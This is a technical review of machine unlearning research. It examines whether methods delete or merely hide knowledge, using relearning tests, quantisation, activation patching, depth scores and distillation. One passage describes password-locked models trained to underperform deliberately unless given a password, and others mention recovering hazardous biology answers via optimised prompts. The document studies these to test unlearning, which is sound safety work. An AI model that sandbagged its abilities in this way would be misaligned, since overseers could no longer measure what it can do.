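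They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors, ten for each. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on those rose significantly, although it had never been trained on the answers. If an unlearned model had improved similarly, an experimenter might have concluded that it still retained the answers.

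Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in TOFU. One possible source is the random split, which can put questions about the same author on both sides because each author has ten. Correct options may also have a recognisable style, or the model may get better at answering multiple-choice questions. Testing a control model that never learned the facts would reveal any of these problems. Deeb and Roger's 31.2% serves as that control for the birthdays.

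In the same paper, Feng and colleagues made one model forget hazardous biology by applying NPO to multiple-choice questions, and another by applying RMU to ordinary text. They then retrained each model on harmless biology in both formats. Recovery generally needed fewer examples when the retraining format matched the one used in unlearning. This suggests that retraining partly undoes a reaction to a particular kind of text. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' networks kept a skill for some task markers and lost it for others.

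They also scored answers in two ways, by the letter the model chose from A to D and by the average probability of the words in each option. Retraining tended to restore the original accuracy when they scored letters, but not when they scored the text, especially in models unlearned with NPO. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, concludes from a benchmark of twelve methods that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning and doesn't measure what models write. Scoring letters therefore made hidden knowledge look more accessible in the retraining experiments, but made forgetting look more complete in Pal's benchmark.

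A high score on multiple-choice letters is still evidence that the information was not deleted. A model that picks the right letter far more often than chance must have information about the answer, provided that the retraining did not supply it. The score on text answers is more relevant to whether a user could get the answer out of the model.

Prompts can add information too. Łucki and colleagues optimised a string of 100 tokens that, when placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions about hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues calculate that specifying that many answers, at 2 bits each, takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain the answers.

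This shows only that the string had room for the answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised it with fewer than ten questions, so information about the other answers would have had to come from a model used in the optimisation. Feng and colleagues tested that possibility by training a small Llama model on all the answers and optimising a string on it with seven questions. The string raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that gain could still reflect better use of what the model already knew. Feng and colleagues also had a model write out its answers after such a string. Its accuracy was only 26.3%, compared with 53.9% when it chose letters.

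Recovery after retraining on a small amount of harmless data is stronger evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than deleted. According to Feng and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues retrained a model unlearned with RMU on just five examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples of other material could teach the model the right answer format, but they could hardly teach it hundreds of specific answers.

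### Retain data and distance between weights

Most of these experiments lack a reference model, but training one is practical with image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget individual training images rather than whole classes. Accuracy on those images was around 50% after unlearning and rose to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten images.

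A classifier can label an image correctly without having seen it before, so a high score alone would not prove that the unlearned networks remembered the forgotten images. But a reference model trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% accuracy on them, which is how much a network could learn from the other training images. The unlearned networks scored 50 points higher after retraining, and that difference must have come from what they had learned earlier. The effect appeared with a wide variety of unlearning methods. This is among the clearest evidence that retraining can uncover suppressed knowledge, because the experiment included a reference model and the retraining data left out the forgotten images.

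Siddiqui and colleagues also found that two comparisons between the original and unlearned weights predict which networks will resist retraining. One is L₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The other is linear mode connectivity, which is whether the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Networks were harder to restore if their weights had moved further from the original or if the loss rose along that line. They used this finding to design unlearning methods that push the weights away from their starting values, and report that these methods resist retraining better than earlier ones.

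This makes sense if unlearning usually leaves a network close to its old weights, where a small change in any suitable direction can bring it back. However, distance does not show what a network has kept. In the two-weight network from the opening section, the weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) give identical outputs, although they are √18, or about 4.2, apart. Changing (1, 4) to (1, 0) moves the weights only 4 but reduces the output to 0. Halfway between the two working networks, at (2.5, 2.5), the output is 6.25 instead of 4, so the loss rises along the line between them. Both the distance and the rise in loss would thus suggest that the equivalent network had changed a great deal.

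*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) increases the distance from the trained weights by repeatedly mixing them with randomly initialised ones. After enough rounds, the result is statistically like an untrained network. This would satisfy any definition of deletion, but the network would also lose everything else it had learned. The practical question is whether a few rounds, combined with training to preserve other abilities, can remove the target before those abilities are lost. For language models, *Distance Is Not Enough* proposes a different predictor of robustness, which it calls the forget–retain alignment gap.

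### Recovery by rounding the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model takes up less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that it can also bring back what a language model was trained to forget. Quantisation involves no training, so the test cannot have taught the model the answers.

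Suppose a quantised weight can only be a multiple of 0.1. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. A change to 0.58 would survive, because 0.58 rounds to 0.6. Unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities tend to make small changes, so rounding can erase many of them and leave something close to a quantised copy of the original model. Because the rounding rule contains no facts about the forget set, any specific answer that returns must have been in the unlearned weights.

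A failed attempt to recover knowledge is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Xu and colleagues reduced their Yi-6B model to 4 bits per weight after 100 unlearning requests, and its accuracy on the forget set stayed at 0%. Rephrased prompts, a standard jailbreak and five worked examples from the forget set gave accuracies of only 0.01% to 0.03%. Relearning on the forget set then brought the same model to 78.2%. Unlearning had probably changed the weights too much for rounding to undo. Unlearning with larger weight changes would therefore pass the quantisation test even if retraining could still restore the knowledge.

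### Models with a skill known to be present

If a relearning test fails to recover a capability, that is evidence the capability is gone only if the test would have recovered a hidden one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that can serve as a positive control. They trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password brings out the skill, so the skill must be in the weights. An experimenter can retrain such a model on prompts without the password, then compare its performance on those prompts with its performance when the password is present.

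A little training was usually enough to restore the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Training on one recognisable kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, and sometimes skills locked with a different password. Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results in models that had learned the lock from the start of training instead of having it added later.

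Multiple-choice questions from MMLU were an exception and took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer contains more information and is harder to memorise than a single letter. Unlearning research relies heavily on multiple-choice tests. A lack of improvement after retraining on a handful of such questions doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the same procedure might fail on a model that certainly has it.

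Recovery also depended on the quality of the demonstrations. Training the locked model on a weaker model's answers made it outperform the weaker model but did not restore its full performance, however many answers the experimenters used. When the task was to explain errors in code, even correct demonstrations left the model well short of full performance, probably because they differed from the way it had learned to answer. Examples of the model's own hidden behaviour restored full performance, but nobody would have those in a real test. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of demonstrating them, often worked too, but only if the model already gave reasonably good answers.

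Password locking is a fairly simple way to hide a skill, because the model only has to recognise one signal and use the skill when that signal appears. A relearning test could detect the hidden skill in every locked model and still miss facts that unlearning has hidden in a more scattered way. The birthdays that Deeb and Roger hid selectively in the upper layers are a closer match for forgotten facts.

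### The controls a relearning test needs

Three networks should go through the same retraining: the unlearned network, the original and a reference model that never learned the target. If their accuracies on the held-out facts afterwards are U, O and R, the share of the target knowledge that survived can be estimated as

(U − R)/(O − R)

The formula uses the original model's score after retraining because retraining may improve that model too, as it may have done in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The reference model's score measures what retraining teaches by itself. Suppose that after retraining the original scores 60% and the unlearned model 53%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is then 53/60, or about 88%. If a reference model scores 25%, the formula subtracts that from both scores and gives 28/35, or 80%. The correction matters more when recovery is low. An unlearned model that only guesses,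 and so scores 25%, would have a recovery rate of 42% by Deeb and Roger's measure, but the formula would correctly give 0.

Some research groups have built reference language models by filtering the training data, as a later section describes. It is easier to get a reference model by using invented facts, since any model made before the facts were invented can serve as one. But invented facts are taught by fine-tuning, and facts learned that way may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. For real facts, an experimenter can at least retrain on material that does not reveal the held-out answers, and use a model that does not know those answers to check that the material doesn't reveal them.

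The retraining also has to be strong enough, and suitable settings may differ from one network to another. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model at the learning rate tested, and another optimiser ruined the general abilities of all of them, so neither setting showed what the models had kept. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates on a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder, and eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original. Relearning can therefore start slowly because the model is resistant to training, even if it still has the knowledge. For this reason, and for lack of a baseline, they distrust relearning time as a measure. Running the same procedure on a model known to have a hidden skill helps to show whether the settings can detect one.

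Researchers should measure accuracy on unrelated material before and after retraining, because recovery from general damage may look like recovery of a specific memory. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting and reporting how much information a test can add, and testing the same knowledge in several formats. They also suggest checking whether a short prompt can make the model reproduce a longer forgotten text word for word. If it can, the text must be in the model, but a model that fails this test may still know what the text says.

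## Image classifiers and language models tested by moving activations between models

A relearning test has to rule out the possibility that retraining taught the network the answers. Activation patching copies activity from one network into another without any training, but the copied activity may itself contain the answer. Jang and colleagues copied activity from original image classifiers into unlearned ones to see whether the unlearned ones could recognize a forgotten class again. Lee and colleagues (the group that compared patching with the logit lens, not the one that studied toxicity) copied in the opposite direction, from unlearned language models into the original model, to see how much this damaged its recall.

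### Finding the features of one class

Jang and colleagues started with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers fine-tuned the model separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They then used 12 unlearning methods to make each network forget one class, birds for CIFAR-10 and gas pumps for ImageNette.

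To find the activity specific to birds, they used a sparse autoencoder. Like the small autoencoder in the second section, it learns to reproduce its input, but it converts the activity at one layer into a longer list of features rather than a shorter one. It keeps the K largest features, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the activity from what is left. K was 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNette. In a network with superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and limiting the autoencoder to a few features per input encourages it to separate them.

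The experimenters then looked for features that indicated the class. They discarded those that were always or never active and gave each remaining feature an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that occur on birds) and recall (the share of birds that activate it). For example, a feature active on 90 of 100 birds and 10 other images has a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.9. If it were also active on 800 more images without birds, its precision would fall to 0.1 and its F1 score to 0.18.

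They kept the 20 best features for CIFAR-10 and the 40 best for ImageNette. Because unlearning might rearrange features, they used a matching algorithm to pair the original network's features with the unlearned network's. Setting the chosen features to zero confirmed that, in CIFAR-10, they were necessary for recognising birds and for little else. Accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, while accuracy on the other classes changed by less than a quarter of a point.

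### Restoration with a multiplier of ten

For the restoration test, Jang and colleagues ran each bird image through both networks and changed the chosen features in the unlearned one:

new value = u + α(o − u)

Here u is the feature's value in the unlearned network and o is its value in the original. The remaining layers of the unlearned network then finished the computation. If accuracy on birds rose, the experimenters concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

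With α = 1, the formula copies the original value, as in ordinary activation patching. Jang and colleagues set α to 10 to amplify the features, which makes the new value 10o − 9u. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in the original network. If the unlearned network has lost it completely, the new value is 10. If half of it is left, the new value is 5.5, and if all of it is left, the new value is 1 and the edit changes nothing. The edit therefore increases the value more when less of the feature is left, which is the opposite of what a test for surviving features should do.

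The table gives accuracy on birds in percent, before restoration and after restoration at each of three layers.

| Method | What it does | Before | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Trains the pretrained network on the other nine classes | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Random labels | Trains on bird images with random labels | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SCRUB | Imitates the original on the other classes and departs from it on birds | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
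| SalUn | Trains on random labels but changes only the most relevant weights | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| L1-sparse | Pushes many weights to zero | 0.0 | 97.6 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent network on birds | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| CF-K | Continues training the last K layers on the other classes | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 |
| EU-K | Retrains the last K layers from scratch on the other classes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

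Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress the class and that a few, especially EU-K, come close to deleting it. On ImageNette, restoration often worked only at the deepest layer. With SCRUB, it raised accuracy on gas pumps to 0.3% at layer 8, 0.5% at layer 9 and 95.9% at layer 10. Jang and colleagues suggest that information about more complex classes is concentrated in deeper layers. But an edit closer to the output passes through fewer layers that could weaken it, so restoration could work better at deeper layers regardless of where the information is.

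For Bad-T and CF-K, "restoration" mostly lowered accuracy. The formula can lower accuracy when a feature is stronger in the unlearned network than in the original. If o = 1 and u = 1.2, the new value is −0.8, so the edit pushes the network away from the class. Jang and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

### Why the retrained network recovered too

The retrained network, which is in effect a reference model, shows the most surprising recovery. Jang and colleagues attribute this recovery to features inherited from pretraining.

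Features inherited from pretraining may well help explain why the correct output scored highest, but they can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining could have taught the network to represent birds, but not which of its ten new outputs stands for birds in CIFAR-10. Its later training included no birds, so it couldn't have learned the link there either.

The bird output may be the highest by default when the activity is unlike that of any other class. On every image of another class, training lowers the bird output by moving its weights away from the activity on that image, so these weights end up pointing away from the other nine classes. A very large activity in an unfamiliar direction might then reduce the other outputs more than the bird output. If so, the answer comes largely from the original network, because the experimenters chose features that reveal whether that network has recognised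 a bird, and then multiplied the difference by ten.

Testing a network trained from random weights on only the nine other classes would help decide between these explanations. If the same restoration left its accuracy on birds low, inherited features would be the better explanation for the retrained network's result. If its accuracy also rose to nearly 100%, the edit would be producing the correct answers, and the other methods' high scores would not be evidence of suppression either.

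Controls that take less work would also help. The experimenters could set α to 1, or make edits of the same size to features unrelated to birds. They could also insert the feature values from a bird image into a picture of a ship. If the network then labelled the ship a bird, a high score on real birds would be little evidence of what the network itself had kept. Samanta and colleagues tested their bias patch this way, on inputs without the target feature. Jang and colleagues report only accuracy on the forgotten class after restoration.

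### Pathways that a patch can switch on

Patching only part of a layer's activity carries another risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates with a very small network. A version of that network has three hidden values. The first equals the input x but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. The third equals x and has an output weight of 1, so it alone produces the output, x.

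Suppose an experimenter runs this network on x = 1 and patches in activity from a run on x = 3, but only along the direction in which the unconnected and dormant values rise equally. The unconnected value differs by 2 between the two runs and the dormant value by 0, so the patch adds 1 to each. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, the same as if the experimenter had patched the value that really carries x. But the patch produces this output by switching on a pathway that is inactive on every normal input, so the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the network uses this direction.

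This also happens in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result from the name-choosing task in GPT-2, where patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Some researchers argue that such effects can still be meaningful, but these effects do not show how the network normally works. The restoration test could have the same problem because it changes a few chosen features and can push them far beyond their usual values. Patching the whole layer with α = 1 would be a useful comparison.

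### What 0% restoration means

The result for EU-K is as hard to interpret as the result for the retrained network. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EU-K as a simple baseline that resets the last K layers to random weights and retrains them without the forget set, while the earlier layers stay frozen. Jang and colleagues do not say what value of K they used.

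If the reset layers all come after the layer being restored, that layer is still identical to the original model's. The difference o − u is then zero, so the edit does nothing and accuracy stays at 0%, even though the bird features are intact. This would fit the result of exactly 0.00% at all three layers on both datasets.

If the reset also reaches the layer being edited, the edit does change that layer's activity. But the later layers have learned their task from scratch without any birds, so they may be unable to turn a bird feature into the right output. The frozen earlier layers could still be computing that feature. In both cases, a result of 0% is compatible with suppression.

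The restoration test could fail badly on a network trained by the method in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024). The method freezes every layer of a classifier except the last, then trains that layer to imitate the original's outputs with the forgotten class ruled out. Training took 6.2 seconds, and the resulting network did about as well as established unlearning methods on tests of its outputs. Its earlier layers still represented the class as before. The restoration formula would leave this network unchanged, so its accuracy on the class would stay at 0% and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the class had been deleted.

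Jeon and colleagues also ran a control that could answer the question for EU-K. They replaced each unlearned network's last layer with an untrained one, froze the earlier layers and trained the new layer on 2% of the training images, including some of the forgotten class. A reference network reached at most 41% accuracy on that class, which shows how much general image features contribute. The networks unlearned with Bad-T, SalUn and random labels all exceeded 82%, so they must have kept much more than general features.

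They also estimated how much information each network's later layers contain about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. They scaled the result as (U − R)/(O − R), as in the relearning tests in the previous section, where U, R and O are the values for the unlearned, reference and original networks. A score of 1 means the network has kept as much information as the original, and 0 means it has no more than the reference. Whether EU-K deletes a class depends heavily on K, the number of final layers retrained. In a ResNet-18, a common convolutional image classifier, retraining the last 5 layers gave 0.528, while retraining the last 10 gave −0.349, which is less information about the class than the reference had.

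Goel and colleagues had already found that frozen layers can retain unwanted information. They swapped the labels of some cats and dogs, trained a network on them and then tried to make it forget the mislabelled images. When they retrained only the last layer, the network still confused cats with dogs more than a reference network did. An ordinary test, in which the network had to forget a whole class, did not detect the remaining information.

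The two studies' results conflict sharply for some methods. Bad-T scored 1.014 on Jeon and colleagues' scale, which suggests that it removed nothing, but restoration never brought the class back in the vision transformer. SCRUB scored −0.056, close to the reference, but restoration brought the class back completely. The restoration formula could produce this pattern, because it makes no edit where activity is unchanged and a large edit where activity has changed a lot. This does not explain every case, since restoration also worked well on SalUn and random labels, which scored 0.936 and 0.830. The networks also differed, since Jeon and colleagues trained theirs from scratch and the vision transformer was pretrained.

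Other evidence supports the claim that many methods suppress a class rather than delete it. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) compared several methods with retraining in a five-layer classifier. Some methods gave the forgotten class a strongly negative output bias, much like that of the suppressed feature in the small autoencoder. Many also kept more of the class's structure in deep layers than a retrained network had. Jang and colleagues' overall conclusion is therefore plausible, but their test can't reliably show which methods it applies to.

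### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues patched in the other direction. They ran the original language model on a question and its correct answer, and replaced its activity at one layer with the unlearned model's. If that activity still carries the fact, the original model should be able to use it and predict the answer almost as well as before. Otherwise, the answer should become less likely.

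The facts came from TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, and the forget set contained 400 of these questions. Lee and colleagues split each answer into an opening, such as "The author's full name is", and the words that state the fact. They supplied the correct text throughout and patched only the positions from which the model predicts those words.

Let s be the log probability of a token in the original model and s′ its log probability after patching layer l. The drop at that layer is the average over the T tokens that state the fact:

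drop = (1/T) Σ (s − s′)

A drop of 2.0 means that patching divided the typical probability of a token by about 7.4. Some damage would occur even if the unlearning had been perfect, and its size tells the experimenters what perfect unlearning would look like. So they first patched in activity from a reference model, trained without the forget set, and called the result the baseline drop, B_l. They then patched in activity from the unlearned model to get D_l. The score combines the two:

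score = Σ B_l · clip(D_l/B_l, 0, 1) / Σ B_l

The clip function sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. The sums include only layers where the baseline drop exceeds 0.05, because the others show no clear difference between the original and the reference. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means the unlearned model's activity is at least as damaging as the reference's at every layer counted.

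Suppose two layers have baseline drops of 2.0 and 1.0, and the unlearned model causes drops of 0.5 and 0.9. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.9, and the score is

(2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.9)/3.0 = 0.47

A simple average of the ratios would be 0.575. The score is lower because most of the fact remains at the layer with the larger baseline drop, which distinguishes the two models better. Without clipping, a drop of 2.5 at the other layer would raise the score to 1, even though the fact is still largely intact at the layer that matters more.

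### How well the score was validated

Lee and colleagues tested the score on models whose training they controlled. They left 10% of the forget set out of one model's training, 50% out of another's and 100% out of a third's. With about 1 billion weights, these models scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. Models with 3 and 8 billion weights had similar scores, though the first two 8-billion models scored somewhat lower, at 0.101 and 0.455.

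The model that scored 1.000 was the reference, so its score is not evidence. The intermediate scores are informative, because a model that has learned half the facts should score about 0 on the facts it learned and 1 on the rest, for an average near 0.5. The results show that the score separates learned facts from facts the model has never seen, but not how the score changes when unlearning has partly erased or hidden a fact.

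The researchers then compared the score with 19 other measures. They called a measure faithful if it could distinguish 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, and expressed this as an AUROC. To test robustness, they created 150 unlearned models with eight methods and various settings, and checked whether each measure stayed stable when they rounded the weights to 4 bits or retrained the models for one pass through the forget set. For a measure that changed from m to m′ after rounding, stability was

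1 − |m′ − m|/(|m′| + |m|)

so a change from 0.2 to 0.3 gives 0.8. For retraining, they compared the change in the unlearned model with the change in the reference model, which also learns from the forget set. The table shows some of the results. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low.

| Measure | What it uses | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
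|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Effect of the unlearned model's activity on the original | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | Word probabilities decoded from each layer | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | Share of the answer that the model can complete correctly | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of the right answer compared with wrong ones | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
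| CKA | Similarity of the geometry of internal activity | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Xu and colleagues used to study whether unlearning was reversible, came last overall. A short round of fine-tuning greatly changes the geometry of a model's activity, whether or not it changes the knowledge stored in the model. The logit lens and even extraction strength, which needs only the model's output, came fairly close to the depth score, so the advantage of patching on these tests is modest.

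None of the 60 models used to measure faithfulness had undergone unlearning, so the faithfulness result of 0.971 does not show that the depth score can distinguish hidden facts from deleted ones. The robustness figures for each measure cover only the unlearned models which that measure classified as having forgotten, so the measures were tested on different sets of models. These figures also track how stable the measure is, not whether the facts return. A more direct test would check whether models with high depth scores need as much training as the reference to relearn the answers, but Lee and colleagues do not report this.

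### Settings and types of question

A threshold of 0.77 best distinguished models trained with the forget set from those trained without it, and Lee and colleagues suggest using it to decide whether a model has erased its target. For each of eight unlearning methods, they picked the settings that did best on other criteria, and only two methods then exceeded the threshold. AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816. UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with the correct words made less likely, scored 0.871.

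Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ moved NPO's score from 0.619, clearly below the threshold, to about 0.82, above it. Jain and colleagues similarly found that a higher learning rate could remove the old skill instead of leaving it hidden under a wrapper.

Researchers can also use the score to track one fact through the layers. Lee and colleagues do this for the answer "historical fiction" in a model that had learned to refuse questions. At layer 11, the logit lens showed a larger loss for this model than for the reference, so by that measure the fact was completely erased there. But patching the same layer into the original model caused only about a tenth of the baseline drop. The original's later layers could evidently still use activity that the logit lens, a fixed decoder, could no longer read. The two measures gave the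 same result at the last layer, as expected, because the only remaining step is the conversion into word probabilities.

As the section on inhibitory neurons mentioned, a model trained to say "I don't know" scored much higher on yes/no questions than on any other type. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of a yes or no, which changes the model more deeply. The position of the patch may be a simpler explanation. A yes/no answer has no words before the fact, so the patch falls at the very start of the answer, where the model has learned to begin its refusal. For other questions, the supplied text has already taken the model past that point. Rewriting the other answers to put the fact first would test this. The yes/no result also rests on only 21 questions.

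### Opposite verdicts on the same network

The two-weight network from the opening section shows how the direction of patching affects the result. With an input of 1, the original version has a hidden value of 1 and an output of 4. The table applies both tests to the three silenced versions. The depth score here uses the drop in output instead of the drop in log probability, and the untrained network is the reference. Patching the untrained network's hidden value of 0.1 into the original would lower the output from 4 to 0.4, so the baseline drop is 3.6.

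| Silenced network | Hidden value | Its output after restoration with α = 10 | Original's output with this hidden value patched in | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Output cut | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Input cut | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

The two tests disagree about all three networks. Restoration indicates that the capability is suppressed in the network with its input cut and erased in the other two, while the depth score indicates the reverse. Restoration depends on whether the layers after the patch still work, and the depth score depends on whether the layers before it still deliver the information. By the definition used here, a capability is suppressed if either set of layers survives in a form that could produce it again, so each test can miss half of the evidence.

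Running both tests at the same layer would therefore reveal more than running either alone, if restoration used whole layers and α = 1. If the original's activity revives the behaviour and the unlearned model's activity damages the original, the break lies before that layer. If neither patch has an effect, the information reaches the layer and the break lies after it. Deletion is most plausible when the original's activity fails to revive the behaviour and the unlearned model's activity does as much damage as the reference's. Even then, other layers or positions might hold the information.

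### Errors that remain in the depth score

The depth score can make a fact look erased when it is still present in the model's activations elsewhere in the text. Lee and colleagues patch only the positions from which the model predicts the answer. Unlearning might stop attention heads from carrying the fact to those positions, which is what Yang and colleagues suspect inhibitory neurons do. Patching would then do as much damage as if the fact were gone, even if it were still present at the position of the author's name.

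A fact can also look erased because the unlearned model stores it in a form that the original's later layers can't use. This may affect RMU, which pushes activations towards a random direction. RMU scored higher for erasure than gradient difference, but when Deeb and Roger made a model forget birthdays it had learned in fine-tuning, retraining recovered far more of them after RMU than after gradient difference. The two results come from different models and facts, so the comparison is only suggestive. General damage can also raise the score, because a broken model's activations disrupt any prediction. Clipping hides damage beyond the reference's level, so Lee and colleagues recommend checking the model's other abilities alongside the score.

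A deleted fact can also look intact, because later layers of the original model can still collect it from positions that the experimenters did not patch. Comparing against the reference model largely corrects for this, because the original can make up for the reference's missing activity in the same way. The score excludes layers where the original does so completely, since their baseline drop is near zero.

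### The price of a reference model

Patching took 19 seconds on one graphics processor for a model with 1 billion weights and about three minutes for one with 8 billion. Producing the reference model takes more compute, except for invented facts such as TOFU's, where a model fine-tuned without the chosen authors is enough.

They also tried omitting the reference and averaging the unlearned model's drops over all layers. This ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994), so it seems good enough for choosing between methods. But the average alone doesn't measure how close a model came to deletion. An average drop of 0.5 would be nearly complete erasure if the reference caused a drop of 0.6, but very little if the reference caused a drop of 5. The models also all descend from one original and were meant to forget the same facts, so the high correlation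 may not hold for other comparisons.

Jang and colleagues designed their restoration test to avoid retraining a network for every request to forget. The test doesn't need a reference network, but the results for the retrained network and for EU-K remain ambiguous until someone applies the same tests to a network that never learned the class.

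## Models that never acquired the capability

Researchers can make a network that never learned a capability, or come close, in three ways. They can train a new network to copy the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning, remove the target material from the data before pretraining, or confine the target knowledge to a few weights during pretraining and then delete those weights.

### Identical outputs from different starting weights

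Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a network that behaves exactly like a reference model also resists relearning as that model does. (This is neither the Lee group that studied toxicity nor the one that developed the depth score.) They trained a language model with about 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They trained a second pair, with about 300 million weights, for arithmetic, with addition and subtraction as the skills to keep and multiplication and division as the skills to forget.

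They then used distillation, as in the experiments on formula networks, to train one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The loss was the KL divergence

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree on every token. The reference model served as teacher for two students. One started from the original model, which knew Korean, and the other from random weights.

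The loss approached zero for both students, so both behaved almost exactly like the reference model, which had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and compared the best results. The student that started from the original model relearned Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference model. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

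The two-weight network from the opening section, with original weights w1 = 1 and w2 = 4, shows how this can happen. Training it in small steps to output 0 keeps w2² − w1² at 15, so it ends at w1 = 0 and w2 = √15, or about 3.87. A second network that starts at w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0 already outputs 0, so the same training changes nothing. The sum of squared gradients is 15 for the first network and 0.01 for the second, so the first learns the original output much faster.

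### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who had a reference model would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced it as the teacher with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and a maximum-entropy method that pushes the model towards giving all tokens equal probability on the forget set. The students started from random weights and trained on the original mixture of data, including the Korean text, for as many steps as the original pretraining. They relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned almost as slowly as the reference model.

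Distillation does not transfer a suppressed capability, or the mechanism suppressing it, because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. If an inhibitory neuron in the teacher exactly cancels an answer, the outputs are the same as if neither the answer nor the neuron existed, so the student cannot learn either from them.

The student can still learn whatever the teacher's outputs reveal. RMU reduced the arithmetic model's accuracy to 6.8% on multiplication and division and to 62% on the retained operations. With the maximum-entropy method, the figures were 1.3% and 80%. The student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its weaker teacher.

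A teacher could also reveal the right tokens by giving them unusually low probability. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 35.1, whereas a model that gave equal probability to all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5. The unlearned model's outputs therefore still carried information about the right tokens. Little of this information should reach the student, because the KL divergence above weights each token by the teacher's probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing.

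### Trading noise against compute

Distillation into a fresh network costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it, with a method called UNDO. It sets the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is a set of random weights, α is the share of the old weights to discard and β is the size of the noise. With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is a fresh network. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as teacher until the student regains 95% of its performance on the retained material.

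Larger values of α made the models more resistant to relearning, but repairing them took more training. At α = 0.6, repair took around 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At the strongest settings, Lee and colleagues report matching a reference model's resistance with 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

In the two-weight network, scaling both weights by 1 − α multiplies the sum of squared gradients by (1 − α)². With α = 0.6, the sum for the student that started from the original falls from 15 to 2.4. That is still 240 times the value for the untrained network, so partial damage may slow relearning without deleting the capability.

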